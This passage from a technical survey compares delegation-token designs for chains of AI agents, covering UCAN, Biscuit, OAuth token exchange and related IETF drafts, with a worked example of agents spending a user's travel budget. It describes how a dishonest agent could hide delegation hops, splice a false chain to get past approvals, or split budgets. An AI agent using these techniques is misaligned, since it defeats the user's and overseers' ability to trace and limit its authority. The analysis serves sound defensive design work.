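Delegations in UCAN's release candidate contain no hash of their proofs, and only the invocation sets the final chain. Payer could therefore attach delegation 3 to either trip, as long as Ana was the subject of both. The earlier version by Zelenka and colleagues linked each delegation to its proofs by hash.

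Leaving the hash out means that if delegation 2 expires and Planner signs a replacement, delegation 3 works again without a new signature from Booker. But the choice of proofs can then determine which of Ana's grants a payment appears to come from, which would make it harder to match payments to entries in a grant log.

### Depth and proof of possession

The maximum depth is a fixed limit on the length of the chain. Payer's token in the table has reached it, so Payer cannot derive another token. Planner could have prevented Booker from creating a token for Payer by setting the maximum to 1 in Booker's token.

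Niyikiza advises issuers against setting the ceiling too low. A holder that cannot create a narrower token may share its broader one instead, the practice attenuation is meant to replace. A low ceiling limits how far authority can travel out of Ana's sight, but it applies only to hops that agents record as new tokens.

Because of proof of possession, copying a token is not enough to use it. For every call, Payer signs a small message containing a fresh identifier, the time, its token's identifier, the tool and all the arguments. The payment service checks the signature with the key in Payer's token and confirms that the signed arguments match the request. If an intermediary changed $430 to $440, the check would fail.

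Someone who intercepted the whole message could still resend it. The recommended tolerance is 30 seconds either side of the verifier's clock, so a copied proof works for about a minute. That is acceptable for reading a calendar, but a repeated payment would cost Ana money. For irreversible actions, the service must remember the identifiers it has accepted and refuse repeats.

Anyone who receives a plain copy of a Biscuit token can use it, but here Payer could not use a copy of Booker's token on its own. Booker would have to sign Payer's requests or share its private key with Payer, and neither would appear in the chain. A proof of possession shows that a key was used but not which program used it.

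The rules also do not limit how many times a holder uses its authority. As with a macaroon, the payment service must keep a record of which bookings are already paid for.

### Three related designs

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, a September 2026 Internet-Draft by Asor (2026), is close to Niyikiza's design and is meant to converge with it. It uses OAuth access tokens with a parent hash, depth fields and an existing OAuth method of proving possession. Its eight-step verification procedure adds one revocation check that Niyikiza leaves out. A token can point to an entry in a published list of revoked tokens, and the verifier checks a cached copy of that list.

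The two drafts use the same field names but do not yet give them the same meanings. In Niyikiza's, a maximum depth of 2 permits two hops after the root token. In Asor's, the token's position must be less than the maximum, so the same value permits only one. Ana's chain to Payer would pass under Niyikiza's rules and fail under Asor's. Both are individual drafts and may change, but an issuer that uses the maximum depth as a safety limit needs to know which rules the verifier follows.

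*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), another September draft by an individual, focuses on requests that cross company boundaries. For example, a person asks an assistant to rent a car, and the assistant hires a booking agent run by another company. Until noon, the person's delegation lets the assistant read bookings, make bookings and authorise payment. When the assistant delegates to the booking agent, it drops the payment permission and shortens the expiry to 11:00. The booking agent sends both links in an HTTP header called Agent-Delegation, and the rental service checks each link against the one before.

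Hassan also lets the chain carry conditions about the person, such as having held an account for two years. An outside party signs a yes or no on whether the person meets them, without revealing the underlying date. The chain may be too large to send in a header, though. Niyikiza estimates that a token is 1 to 4 kilobytes and warns that chains of two or more will often exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web infrastructure accepts in headers. Hassan does not fix the size or format of a link, so the problem may be smaller in that design.

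Hassan's draft limits the number of operations that change something. The verifier keeps the count itself and identifies the chain by a hash of the root link's signature. Every branch from the same root draws on one count, so Planner could not get a fresh allowance by hiring another agent. This partly solves the problem of separate tokens that together exceed Ana's limit, but the verifier counts operations, not dollars. Each verifier also keeps its own count, and Hassan acknowledges that a chain presented to several services at once could use its full allowance at each.

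AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gateway between agents and their tools. The delegator signs each delegation, which must keep the same action and resource, cannot increase the number of calls or the lifetime, and must reduce the remaining delegation depth. The gateway walks the chain from the last token to the first and checks every hop for revocation. A shared audit log records issuance, refusals and delegations.

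In AgentCap's tests, the median time for a three-level chain was 151.4 microseconds. AgentCap also rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, in two scenarios written for the evaluation. Most of the evaluation concerns instructions that an attacker plants in what an agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, the success rate against GPT-4o fell from 45.63 per cent to 5.09 per cent with AgentCap, based on a single run of each condition. This result is good evidence for checking authority outside the model, but we can learn little from it about long chains.

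AgentCap comes closest to giving an overseer a full record of the hops, because one deployment runs the policy engine, the gateway and the log. Suresh and Gao leave delegation across independently administered agents to future work. If Planner, Booker and Payer belong to different companies, no party can run the shared log unless all three agree on one.

### Why holders want to delegate offline

Proponents of offline delegation have reasons unrelated to hiding hops. Niyikiza objects to OAuth token exchange mainly because each hop requires a round trip to the authorization server. An orchestrator that starts many short tasks in quick succession would have to wait for the server each time, and a server outage would stop all delegation.

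The speed argument is weaker for agents that run on language models. Prakash's test run took about 2.7 seconds, almost all of it unrelated to tokens. If an exchange with a distant server took 50 milliseconds, two hops would add 100 milliseconds, or less than 4 per cent. The delay would matter more for an orchestrator that uses ordinary code to hand out hundreds of small jobs.

Availability is a better reason, because an agent on a ship, in a factory with an unreliable connection or in an isolated network may have no server to ask. Zelenka and colleagues designed UCAN for data that may live on several devices and services at once, where no single server controls access. If every hop had to go through a server, such systems could not delegate while disconnected.

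The case for signed chains is also strong across organisations. Hassan's rental service receives a request from software two hops away from the customer, run by a company the customer has never dealt with. With a signed chain, the service can confirm that the authority came from the customer without calling everyone in between, and the assistant's company doesn't need an account with the service's authorization server.

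The service still needs a trustworthy copy of the first key in the chain. Niyikiza and Asor assume that the verifier already has a list of trusted root keys, and Hassan requires a configured source of keys. Offline verification removes the need to contact a server at each hop, but someone must still decide in advance whose root grants the rental service will accept.

Asor describes the online and offline designs as two halves of one design, one with a server in the path and one without. If a server handles every hop, it already has the parent, the limits and the expiry. Without a server, the chain must carry enough evidence for the verifier to reconstruct them, and only those who receive the chain get that evidence.

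### The price of working offline

Niyikiza's draft does not cover revoking individual tokens. Niyikiza says that offline delegation gives up fine-grained revocation in exchange for verification that does not depend on a server, and calls the trade-off "inherent in the verification model". The draft allows for a later document on cancelling a token and all its descendants, with verifiers enforcing the cancellation.

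Until then, the main protection is a short lifetime. Niyikiza recommends a maximum of 90 days for any token and much less in practice, with the last token in a chain lasting only as long as one tool call. Asor recommends seconds to minutes for such tokens. Short lifetimes work well when agents can easily reach the issuer to get new root tokens, but Niyikiza concedes that deployments with unreliable connections may need longer ones. The systems with the best reason to delegate offline may therefore have to accept the longest exposure after a mistake.

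UCAN lets a party that issued a delegation in the chain revoke it later, but a verifier has to learn of the revocation before it can act on it. Asor's published revocation lists shorten this delay but do not eliminate it, since a verifier with an old copy will keep accepting a revoked token until it fetches an updated list.

As with macaroons, narrowing also leaves the giver's own token valid, so anyone who steals Booker's key can spend up to $800 until that token expires. Hassan says the draft shares this problem with Asor's and does not solve it.

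### Who sees the chain

To let Payer prove its authority, Booker has to give it the earlier delegations or tokens along with the new one. Information about the chain therefore travels in the same direction as the authority. Payer learns about Planner, but Planner does not learn about Payer. The table shows which parts of the chain each party has received if nobody sends any additional reports:

| Party | After Booker delegates to Payer | After Payer pays |
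|---|---|---|
| Ana and her issuer | Root grant | Root grant |
| Grant log | Root grant | Root grant |
| Planner | Root grant, first hop | Root grant, first hop |
| Booker | Root grant, both hops | Root grant, both hops |
| Payer | Root grant, both hops | Root grant, both hops |
| Payment service | Nothing | Root grant, both hops, payment |

Niyikiza's draft states that the authorization server does not need to store or track the tokens that holders derive. Ana's issuer can verify a chain if someone shows it one, but no step of delegation or payment requires anyone to show it the chain.

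Zelenka and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in UCAN. They say a recipient can pass authority on "without alerting their delegator", and that nobody can be sure of knowing every sub-delegation because that would require all processes to be online. They advise giving each recipient as little authority as possible for as short a time as possible.

The payment service sees more than Ana does, but only the delegation path that leads to the request it is handling. If Booker gave tokens to ten agents and only Payer used one, the service would receive information about Payer but not about the other nine. Their tokens would remain valid until they expired, and would be visible only to Booker and the agents that received them.

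## OAuth token exchange: narrowing authority through a server

If Booker had asked an authorization server for those ten tokens, the server would have issued all ten and could have recorded them, including the nine that no agent used. In OAuth token exchange, a server issues every new token, so it can record each hop that produces one. But Jones and colleagues' standard lets each server decide what a new token contains and whether it mentions the earlier agents.

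### One exchange, field by field

Suppose Planner holds an access token from Ana's authorization server and wants Booker to have a narrower one. Planner sends the server a request with these fields:

```
grant_type           token exchange
subject_token        Planner's access token
subject_token_type   access token
actor_token          Booker's identity token
actor_token_type     JSON Web Token
audience             payment service
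scope                pay:airline:max800
```

The subject token identifies the party on whose behalf the new token will be used. Here that is Ana, although Planner holds the subject token. The optional actor token identifies the party that will use the new token. Booker can get one by logging in to the server with its own credentials, then pass it to Planner.

The audience is the service where Booker will use the token. The scope is a list of short strings whose meanings each service defines. The standard has no field for an amount of money, so the $800 limit works only if the payment service is programmed to interpret the invented string `pay:airline:max800`.

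A request that lists several services and several scopes asks for every scope at every service. If Planner listed the calendar and payment services along with the scopes for reading calendars and making payments, it would also be asking for the right to make payments at the calendar service. Jones and colleagues advise clients to ask for less, and a server can refuse a request that names too many services.

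The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and replies:

```
access_token         Booker's new token
issued_token_type    access token
token_type           Bearer
expires_in           3600
scope                pay:airline:max800
```

Booker's new token is a bearer token that lasts an hour. If its scope differs from what Planner requested, the server must include the scope in its response so that Planner can tell.

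The token exchange standard does not require the new token to permit less than the input token, so any narrowing depends on the server's policy. A badly configured server could give Booker more authority than Planner had. By contrast, a macaroon's holder cannot remove a limit, and a verifier following Niyikiza's rules rejects a token that permits more than its parent.

The exchange also leaves Planner's token unchanged and does not link it to Booker's. If Ana cancels Planner's token, Booker's keeps working until it expires, unless the server's operator has built a way to cancel both. The operator also decides whether Planner must prove its own identity to make the request. If the operator doesn't require this, a thief can trade a stolen token for others.

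Booker could instead make the request itself, as the service that receives a token does in the standard's main example. For Ana's trip, Planner would first have to send Booker a token to exchange. Unless that token worked only at Booker's own service, Booker could skip the exchange and use the token to spend up to $2,000.

### Delegation and impersonation

The server can issue two kinds of token, which Jones and colleagues call delegation and impersonation. The contents of Booker's token would differ by one field:

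```
Delegation                        Impersonation
  subject:   Ana                    subject:   Ana
  audience:  payment service        audience:  payment service
  scope:     pay:airline:max800     scope:     pay:airline:max800
  act:       Booker
```

The `act` field, short for "actor", shows that Booker is acting for Ana. Without it, the token records none of the delegation chain, however long, and the payment service treats Booker as if Booker were Ana. A token may also carry the identifier of the client that requested it, but that would be Planner, not Booker, who will use the token.

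Planner can partly control whether Booker gets a delegation token or an impersonation token. If Planner's request has no actor token, the server cannot issue a delegation token, but it can issue an impersonation token if its policy allows. If Planner does send an actor token, the server may still leave the actor out of the token it issues. An agent could therefore hide a hop from the payment service without forging anything, as long as it found a server that permits impersonation.

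### The nested list of actors

When Booker asks the server for a token for Payer, the server can put the earlier actors inside the new `act` field:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "pay:airline27:max450",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "booker",
      "act": { "sub": "planner" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost name is the current actor, and the innermost is the earliest. The `act` field holds only identity information, so the payment service learns that Booker was in the chain but not that Booker's limit was $800 or when it expired.

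The standard also requires the payment service to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors are "informational only", so a payment service that distrusts Booker cannot refuse Payer's request on that ground without violating the standard. In UCAN, by contrast, a fault in any delegation in the chain is enough to reject the request.

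The number of names can also differ from the number of hops. Binula, a developer implementing the standard, told the working group's mailing list that when an actor exchanged the same token twice, to change the token's audience or narrow its scope, the actor's identifier appeared twice in the list of names. The standard does not tell servers whether to merge such repeats. If Booker narrowed its own token before delegating to Payer, one server might list Booker twice and another once, for the same two hops.

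A separate field, `may_act`, gives Ana's server some control over future delegation. If the server names Booker in the `may_act` field of Planner's token, it can later check that Planner is delegating to Booker and refuse anyone else. But the field is optional, and whoever issues the token has to know in advance which agents Planner will need.

### What the server can record

By the time Payer asks for payment, Ana's server has handled both exchanges. For each one, it could have saved the requester, subject, actor, audience, scope, lifetime and time of the request. Its record can therefore contain more than the tokens do, as the table shows for a chain that stays within one server.

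| Party | With delegation tokens | With impersonation tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's authorization server | Both hops, with limits | Both requests, but perhaps not who received each token |
| Payment service | The names of all three agents | Ana's name only |
| Grant log | Root grant | Root grant |
| Ana | Root grant, unless the server's operator shows her more | Root grant, unless the server's operator shows her more |

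The gap in the top right cell comes from the missing actor token. If Planner requests a narrower token without naming an actor and then gives that token to Booker, the server's record of the request looks the same as if Planner had narrowed the token for its own use.

The standard does not require the server to keep a record or show it to anyone. An operator that keeps one holds it privately and could change it later without Ana being able to tell. The operator could submit each exchange to a grant log, but OAuth does not require it.

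This visibility also depends on agents using the server. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token that a client can narrow for another client without contacting the server each time, for reasons similar to those behind UCAN. Under this design, the server would no longer record each hop.

### Crossing into another organisation

Booker's company may run its own authorization server and accept only tokens from it. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing OAuth procedures to carry authority from Ana's server (A) to the company's server (B).

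1. Planner sends server A a token exchange request that names server B as the target.
2. Server A returns an authorization grant, a signed statement about Ana and her authority that server B can read.
3. Planner presents the grant to server B and receives an access token for Booker's service.

Booker's later hop to Payer goes through server B alone.

| Server | What it can record | What it does not see |
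|---|---|---|
| A (Ana's side) | Planner's request for a grant to use at server B | The token B issues, Booker's hop to Payer, the payment |
| B (Booker's company) | The grant from server A, the token for Booker's service, Booker's hop to Payer | Anything about Ana's authority or earlier hops that server A left out of the grant |

If the payment service used a third server, C, the same steps would repeat at the next boundary, and server C would have only what server B had passed on. Each server can also add, change or remove fields as authority crosses a boundary, and the design does not specify a format for the result. Server B could therefore receive a full list of actors, a shortened one or none.

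An investigator who wanted Ana's whole chain would need the records of every server involved and a way to match them. Two companies may use different identifiers for Planner, and they may not want to share their logs with each other.

This work is further along than most proposals for agents. It is a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group rather than from an individual, and by May 2026 it had reached Last Call, the IETF-wide review before publication. A reviewer who assessed how the design would work in operation marked that month's version "Not Ready", and the group has since issued a revision dated 19 June.

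### Chain splicing

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a weakness in the nested list to the working group. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) describes how a dishonest agent in the middle of a chain can get an honest server to sign a false delegation history.

Suppose Ben, another customer of Ana's server, uses an agent called Lodger to pay for hotels. Booker has turned dishonest and has found a copy of Lodger's identity token in a log file that both agents' operators can read. Booker sends the server an ordinary exchange request:

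```
subject_token   Booker's token for Ana's trip
actor_token     Lodger's identity token
```

The server verifies the signatures on both tokens and issues a new one. Its subject is Ana, its current actor is Lodger, and the earlier actors are Booker and Planner. Lodger has never worked for Ana and has no record of the token. If the new token is a bearer token, Booker can now use it to spend Ana's money in Lodger's name.

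The standard makes this possible because it requires the server to validate each token but not to check that the two belong to the same task. The list of actors is also plain text, which the server copies from the old token into the new one and then signs as a whole. The signature proves that the server issued the list but provides no evidence from Planner, Booker or Lodger that any of them took part.

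In one of Chhaya's examples, a company lets an agent roll back its live systems, but only under an on-call engineer's authority and after extra approvals. A compromised build agent splices the rollback agent into an ordinary release, and the resulting token makes it look as if a release manager had started the rollback. If the company's systems use the chain to decide what to allow, the attacker gets past the approvals.

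Chhaya expects defenders of the standard to answer that earlier actors are informational only. He replies that any identity data in a log will end up in an audit, where a forged chain can put the blame on the wrong agent. His own example supports a stronger reply. The false entry in the forged token is Lodger, the current actor, so the rule about earlier actors does not cover it. The current actor is the only one the standard tells services to consider.

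The argument is weaker if Lodger willingly hands over its credential. Booker has then passed Ana's authority to Lodger, and the chain in the token is accurate. Permission from Ana's side is missing, but that is a matter for the server's policy. The token format is at fault only when somebody uses Lodger's credential without Lodger's knowledge.

Chhaya rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the delegation history. He worked from the text of the standard and used two AI models, Claude and Gemini, to help analyse and check the argument. The report describes no attack on a running product. The reasoning is easy to follow and looks correct, but it doesn't show how many real servers would accept the mismatched pair. A server that enforced `may_act` would refuse the pair unless Lodger's name was on the list.

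### Replies from the working group

The replies came from individuals and were not a decision by the group. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a draft about agents acting for users, agreed that the gap exists and that it includes the lack of a rule tying `may_act` to the actor token. But she objected to requiring the whole chain to be defined in advance, because an agent often learns which sub-agents it needs only while doing the job. Listing every possible sub-agent in `may_act` at the start could produce very large tokens.

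She suggested that the server instead accept an exchange only if the subject token's audience matched the identity in the actor token. If Ana's token were meant for Booker, Booker could not present it alongside Lodger's credential.

Chhaya thought this was the right check but found a way around it. Booker could first ask the server for a new token whose audience is Lodger, then use that token in the exchange. The audiences would match, and the splice would succeed. To prevent this, the server has to decide whether Booker may delegate to Lodger at all, either by policy or by asking Ana. Chhaya also noted that a large service may run many instances, each with its own identity, so a simple comparison would fail, and that a token with no audience or several would weaken the check.

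Jean-François Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied on 12 March. He argued that accepting or refusing an exchange is a risk decision for each server, and doubted that one rule could fit them all. He favoured more security guidance but not more mandatory requirements. He agreed that the chain of actors needs a standard, in a separate draft, but warned that the chain discloses past interactions as well as providing an audit trail.

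Lombardo also rejected the real-world precedent in Chhaya's report, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Entra ID login service. That vulnerability was caused by unsigned tokens and a service that did not check which customer a token belonged to. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than he had made it sound. He then asked only that the specification name the attacks, so that developers would know to look for them. To his knowledge, no mainstream authorization server checks the integrity of a delegation chain.

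Lombardo's position is reasonable for a single company that runs its own server and knows its own agents. It is harder to defend when the chain crosses companies, because server B then inherits whatever server A accepted, with no way to check how careful server A's checks were.

### Signing each hop

Several 2026 proposals add evidence about individual hops to the token. The ones below, all individual Internet-Drafts without IETF endorsement, differ mainly in who signs.

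*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026, last revised in June) defines six profiles, or sets of rules, that a deployment can choose between. Three are "declared", meaning that the authorization server alone vouches for the chain, and three are "verified", meaning that each actor also signs a proof of its own step. Within each group, the profiles offer different levels of privacy by varying how many earlier actors a recipient can see.

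In a verified profile, the token carries a running commitment, a value that ties the latest step to all earlier ones. As with the chain of codes in a macaroon, nobody can drop or swap an earlier step without changing the later values. A reader can check the signed proofs against the commitment to confirm that each named actor took part, in that order, but only if somebody has kept the proofs.

Every profile also gives the workflow an identifier that stays the same through all its exchanges. If servers A and B both kept records, an investigator could use this identifier to match the records.

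An actor is added to the list only when it acts towards a later hop, not when it receives a token. Booker's name appears when Booker exchanges its token to reach Payer. If Booker takes Planner's authority and does nothing with it, no later token will name Booker. An optional acknowledgement, signed by the recipient, can still show that Booker accepted the hop.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, keep the `act` field and add a second one, `delegation_chain`, with a record for each hop. For Booker's hop to Payer, a simplified record would be:

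```
delegator       Booker
delegatee       Payer
time            Wednesday 10:02
scope           pay:airline27:max450
root evidence   grant log entry 3
signatures      authorization server (required)
                Booker (recommended)
```

The record can include the authority passed on at that hop, which `act` cannot. Liu and colleagues also require each hop's authority to be no broader than the previous hop's, a rule that token exchange lacks. Both signatures cover the same fields. When both are present, a dishonest server cannot invent a delegation by Booker, and Booker cannot later deny having made it.

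The root evidence field refers to the consent from which the whole chain derives. Its format is open, so it could hold the number of Ana's entry in the grant log, and anyone who received Payer's token could then look up the grant behind it. But someone who started from entry 3 in the log would find nothing there about Booker or Payer.

Splicing is only partly solved because Payer does not sign the record, so Booker could still name Lodger as the recipient. Booker's signature would show which agent made that claim, but if the deployment leaves out this recommended signature, the reader has to trust the server.

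Liu and colleagues also let the server pause a delegation and ask the user to approve it. The server would answer Planner's request with a web address where Ana could review and approve Booker's authority, and Planner would then try again. The server might do this for a new agent, a risky operation or a hop into another company. Ana would then learn of a hop before it took effect, which nothing else in token exchange provides. But an orchestrator that delegates to ten agents could trigger ten requests to her, so how much she sees depends on when the server chooses to ask.

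*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) sets common rules for representing actors in several kinds of OAuth token, and two companion drafts add evidence. One of them, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, covers the issuing side. A receipt preserves details of the token issued at one hop, including any key the token was bound to, so a recipient need not rely only on the latest issuer. The key is kept as a historical record, and nobody has to prove possession of it again.

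McGuinness calls receipt coverage complete when every visible hop in the `act` list has a matching receipt. Because only visible hops need receipts, a server could leave out both Booker's entry in the list and Booker's receipt, and the coverage would still be complete.

In the other companion draft, the agents produce actor proofs. The actor added at each visible hop signs a statement that it took part and what target it authorised for that hop, and each proof links to the previous one by hash. Booker could not add Lodger with only a copied identity token, because it would also need a signature from Lodger's key. The verifier must already have a trusted copy of every actor's public key, which will be easier to arrange among a few business partners than between agents that have just found each other.

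| Design | Who signs for a hop | What a later reader can check | Does adding Lodger need Lodger's key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain token exchange | The latest server, for the whole token | That this server issued this list of names | No |
| Prasad and colleagues, declared | The server | That the server vouches for the chain under stated rules | No |
| Prasad and colleagues, verified | The server and the actor | That each actor signed its own step, in order | Yes |
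| Liu and colleagues | The server and, preferably, the agent giving authority | Who gave authority to whom, when and, if recorded, within what limits | No |
| Actor receipts | The issuer at each hop | That each listed hop matches a token issued at the time | No |
| Actor proofs | The actor added at the hop | That the actor agreed to take part, and for what target | Yes |

Of the protections in the table, a signature from Lodger's key is the strongest against splicing, but it fails if Booker steals the key or if one company runs both agents. Even a perfect set of signatures covers only the hops where somebody requested a token.

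The evidence also travels inside the token, as in UCAN. Payer and the payment service would receive the receipts, proofs or records, but Ana would have to ask one of them, or a server's operator, for a copy.

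## What a log of root grants shows and misses

Ana can't ask for a copy until she knows whom to ask. Her entry in the grant log names Planner but gives her no way to find Booker, Payer or the servers they used. If such a log receives every root grant and no other grants, Ana's entry is still useful, because some of its limits bind every agent down the chain, including those she has never heard of.

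### When a hop becomes visible

An outsider could notice a hop when an agent makes it, when somebody uses the token it produced, or when somebody cancels it. The table shows who learns of Booker's hop to Payer at each moment.

| Token | Booker makes the hop | Payer uses the token | Someone cancels the hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Booker and Payer | Nobody new: the payment service receives more caveats but cannot tell that there was a hop | The payment service, if someone sends it the signature to refuse |
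| Biscuit | Booker and Payer | The payment service receives another block, without a reliable name | Readers of the revocation list receive the block's identifier |
| UCAN | Booker and Payer | The payment service receives both keys | The payment service receives the delegation's hash and perhaps the path to it |
| Attenuating Authorization Token | Booker and Payer | The payment service receives both keys and the limits | Nobody: Niyikiza's draft has no way to cancel one token |
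| OAuth delegation token | Booker, Payer and the authorization server | The payment service receives both names | The authorization server |
| OAuth impersonation token | Booker, Payer and the authorization server, which may not learn Payer's name | The payment service receives only Ana's name | The authorization server |

The grant log does not appear in any cell of the table. Cancelling a hop rarely reveals it, because whoever cancels it must already know about it. The table covers the case where Booker made a new token for Payer rather than copying its own.

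### The most that any agent could request

Ana can learn one important thing from her entry, which is the worst single request that any agent could make under her grant. Let S0 be the set of requests that the grant permits, S1 the set that Planner passes to Booker, and S2 the set that Booker passes to Payer. If each hop can only narrow authority, then:

```
S2 ⊆ S1 ⊆ S0
```

Every request in S2 is also in S1, and every request in S1 is also in S0, so Payer cannot make a request outside Ana's grant. Adding more hops doesn't change S0. Ana can therefore rule out a payment of $2,500, or any payment after Friday at 18:00, without knowing that Payer exists.

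Macaroons, Biscuit, UCAN and Niyikiza's tokens all enforce this narrowing. Plain OAuth token exchange does not, so under it Ana's entry limits Booker and Payer only if every server along the chain narrows the tokens it issues.

The log entry must also describe the token accurately. If the entry gives a limit of $2,000 but the token has no limit, Ana will reason from the wrong limit. A log could reduce this risk by requiring each entry to include a hash of the root token, which a payment service could check against the token it receives. The guarantee doesn't cover root grants that have no log entry, such as one that nobody submitted or that an attacker made with a stolen key.

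### Why the guarantee fails for money

Suppose Planner hires ten sub-agents and grants each one authority to spend $800. Each grant is narrower than Planner's own authority, as the hotel agent's $1,500 token was, so a verifier that checks the grants one at a time will accept them all.

```
each token:                 $800 ≤ $2,000
all ten together:    10 × $800 = $8,000 > $2,000
```

Containment limits each request but not their total, as a budget would. If the payment service checked each payment separately, even one sub-agent could exceed Ana's $2,000 limit by making three $800 payments, which total $2,400. Ana can't tell from an entry that reads "up to $2,000" whether the amount applies to each payment or to the total, so a useful grant log would need to record which.

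The payment service can enforce a total by keeping one running sum for each root grant. With a macaroon, it can identify the grant by the identifier "grant 7731", which appears in every token made from Ana's original. With a Biscuit, it can use the first block, and with a UCAN chain, the first delegation. An OAuth server would have to add its own grant identifier.

With a running total, the ten sub-agents still hold $8,000 of apparent authority, but they can spend only $2,000 of Ana's money. If two of them pay $800 each, $400 remains, and the other eight sub-agents' tokens may fail when used. The running total protects Ana even if nobody knows how many sub-agents there are, but it does not protect a sub-agent that relied on its token to promise an airline $800.

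Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address both problems. Their October paper concerns agents that rewrite their own code, or split into several successors. An agent with a budget of 100 units creates two successors, and a rule that checks each one separately lets both inherit the full budget, so the pair can spend 200. Their central rule, in Ana's terms, is:

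```
money already spent + budgets still held by active agents ≤ root grant
```

When an agent splits, a ledger retires it and divides its unspent budget among its successors in a single step. Ten successors of an agent with $2,000 left could receive $200 each, but not $800 each. An agent's spending stays on the root grant's account after the agent retires, so replacing the agent doesn't restore its budget. In one test, an agent had spent 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could use only the remaining 10.

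This protection requires the ledger to register every split before the new agents can act, so Zhu and Wang's proof does not cover agents that delegate offline. A running total at the payment service is a weaker protection, but it works with offline delegation because the service needs to recognise only the root grant. Several services would have to share the total, as with the operation count in Hassan's draft.

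Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 32 cases of their own, 14 that a system should allow and 18 that it should refuse. Their full design classified all 32 correctly. A rule that checked each successor separately got 29 right, missing the copied budget and two cases in which a successor relied on authority that had ended. The competing rules were simplified models rather than products, and the prototype does not authenticate whoever submits a request. The tests therefore support the accounting logic but are little evidence of how a deployed system would perform.

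Containment can also fail when a verifier checks the parts of a request separately. Suppose Ana's grant lets an agent send public files to anyone and private files only to her lawyer. Planner gives one sub-agent access to private files and another permission to write to anyone. Each permission uses values that appear in Ana's grant, but together the two sub-agents could send a private file to a stranger. Zhu and Wang avoid this by treating the file, recipient and purpose as one combination that the grant must permit. A log entry would also have to list the permitted combinations, because separate lists of files and recipients wouldn't show that private files may go only to the lawyer.

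### Who holds the authority, and how many agents there are

Ana can tell from the log that Planner received authority and when that authority expires. If every hop keeps or shortens the expiry, nobody will hold authority under this grant after Friday at 18:00. Until then, the log entry would look the same whether one agent held authority or a thousand did.

The payment service's records would not give her a reliable count either, because unused tokens don't appear in them. UCAN's revocation specification warns that malicious holders can avoid detection by hiding a capability until they use it. Malicious agents, which a cautious owner would most want to count, may therefore be the last to appear in the records.

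A maximum depth in the root token helps less than it seems to, because it limits how many hops authority can travel from Planner but not how many agents each agent can hire. With a limit of two hops, Planner could hire ten agents and each of those could hire ten more, making 111 agents including Planner.

### Who acted

To find out who used the authority, Ana might check the ordinary logs of the services involved. Many services record a trace, a set of linked entries that shows which call caused which. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that such records cannot, in general, show which delegation an action belonged to.

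The proof needs only two actions and two delegations. Suppose Ana has authorised two trips, one to Lisbon and one to Oslo, and the payment service's log contains payments of $430 and $380, both by Payer. The first payment could be for Lisbon and the second for Oslo, or the other way round. If no field in the log records the delegation, the log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the field is missing, but that assumption fairly describes many existing logs.

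In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, the apparent number of jobs depends on how the actions are grouped. An agent reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report, and each of these five actions has its own trace. Grouping by time suggests one job, by tool two, and by trace five. A weaker example has six actions in two traces, which they say could be divided either by trace or by tool. Both methods produce the same division, because all three actions in the first trace use Google Drive and none in the second do.

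Their experiments measure how inaccurate such guesses are. They generated artificial activity for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with trace identifiers on 60 to 80 per cent of events, and ran three kinds of job 3,000 times each. One kind read from several tools in parallel, another delegated work to sub-agents, and the third repeatedly retried failed steps. Of the three methods, one grouped events by trace, another by closeness in time, and the third by a combination of trace, time, user, agent and tool.

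| Method | Measure | Parallel reads | Sub-agents | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Median share of a delegation's events found | 0.06 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Trace | Median number of possible groupings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | Median share of a delegation's events found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time | Median number of possible groupings | 169 | 10,856 | 130 |
| Mixture | Median share of a delegation's events found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
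| Mixture | Median number of possible groupings | 1,543 | 107,718 | 1,107 |

These values are from the paper's results table. The paper's text attributes the 10,856 groupings to the trace method, which conflicts with the table.

Grouping by trace gave a single answer each time, but for parallel reads it typically missed 94 per cent of the delegation's events. The other two methods usually found everything, though the score does not fall when a method includes events that belong to someone else. A method that put all of a user's activity into one group would score perfectly, so an investigator could not rely on the score to identify the responsible agent.

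The trace method did best on the jobs with sub-agents because each delegation in this simulation produced one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence of the set-up. Their results show that the guesses can fail badly under the conditions they chose, but not how often real systems meet those conditions.

The proposed remedy is a gateway between agents and tools that labels each call, as it happens, with a delegation identifier and a link to any parent delegation. In a small test, this added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. The gateway identified every covered event correctly, but its design guarantees that result. It cannot record calls that bypass it.

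If the payment service stored the root grant's identifier with each payment, Ana could match a payment to entry 3 in the log. To find out whether Booker or Payer made the payment, she would need a token that names them and a service that stores the names.

### Cancelling the whole grant

Ana can withdraw the agents' authority without a list of them. The payment service can refuse the item it would use to keep a running total, which is the macaroon's identifier, the first Biscuit block or the first UCAN delegation. Every token that depends on that item then fails, including tokens that Booker made offline and has never shown anyone.

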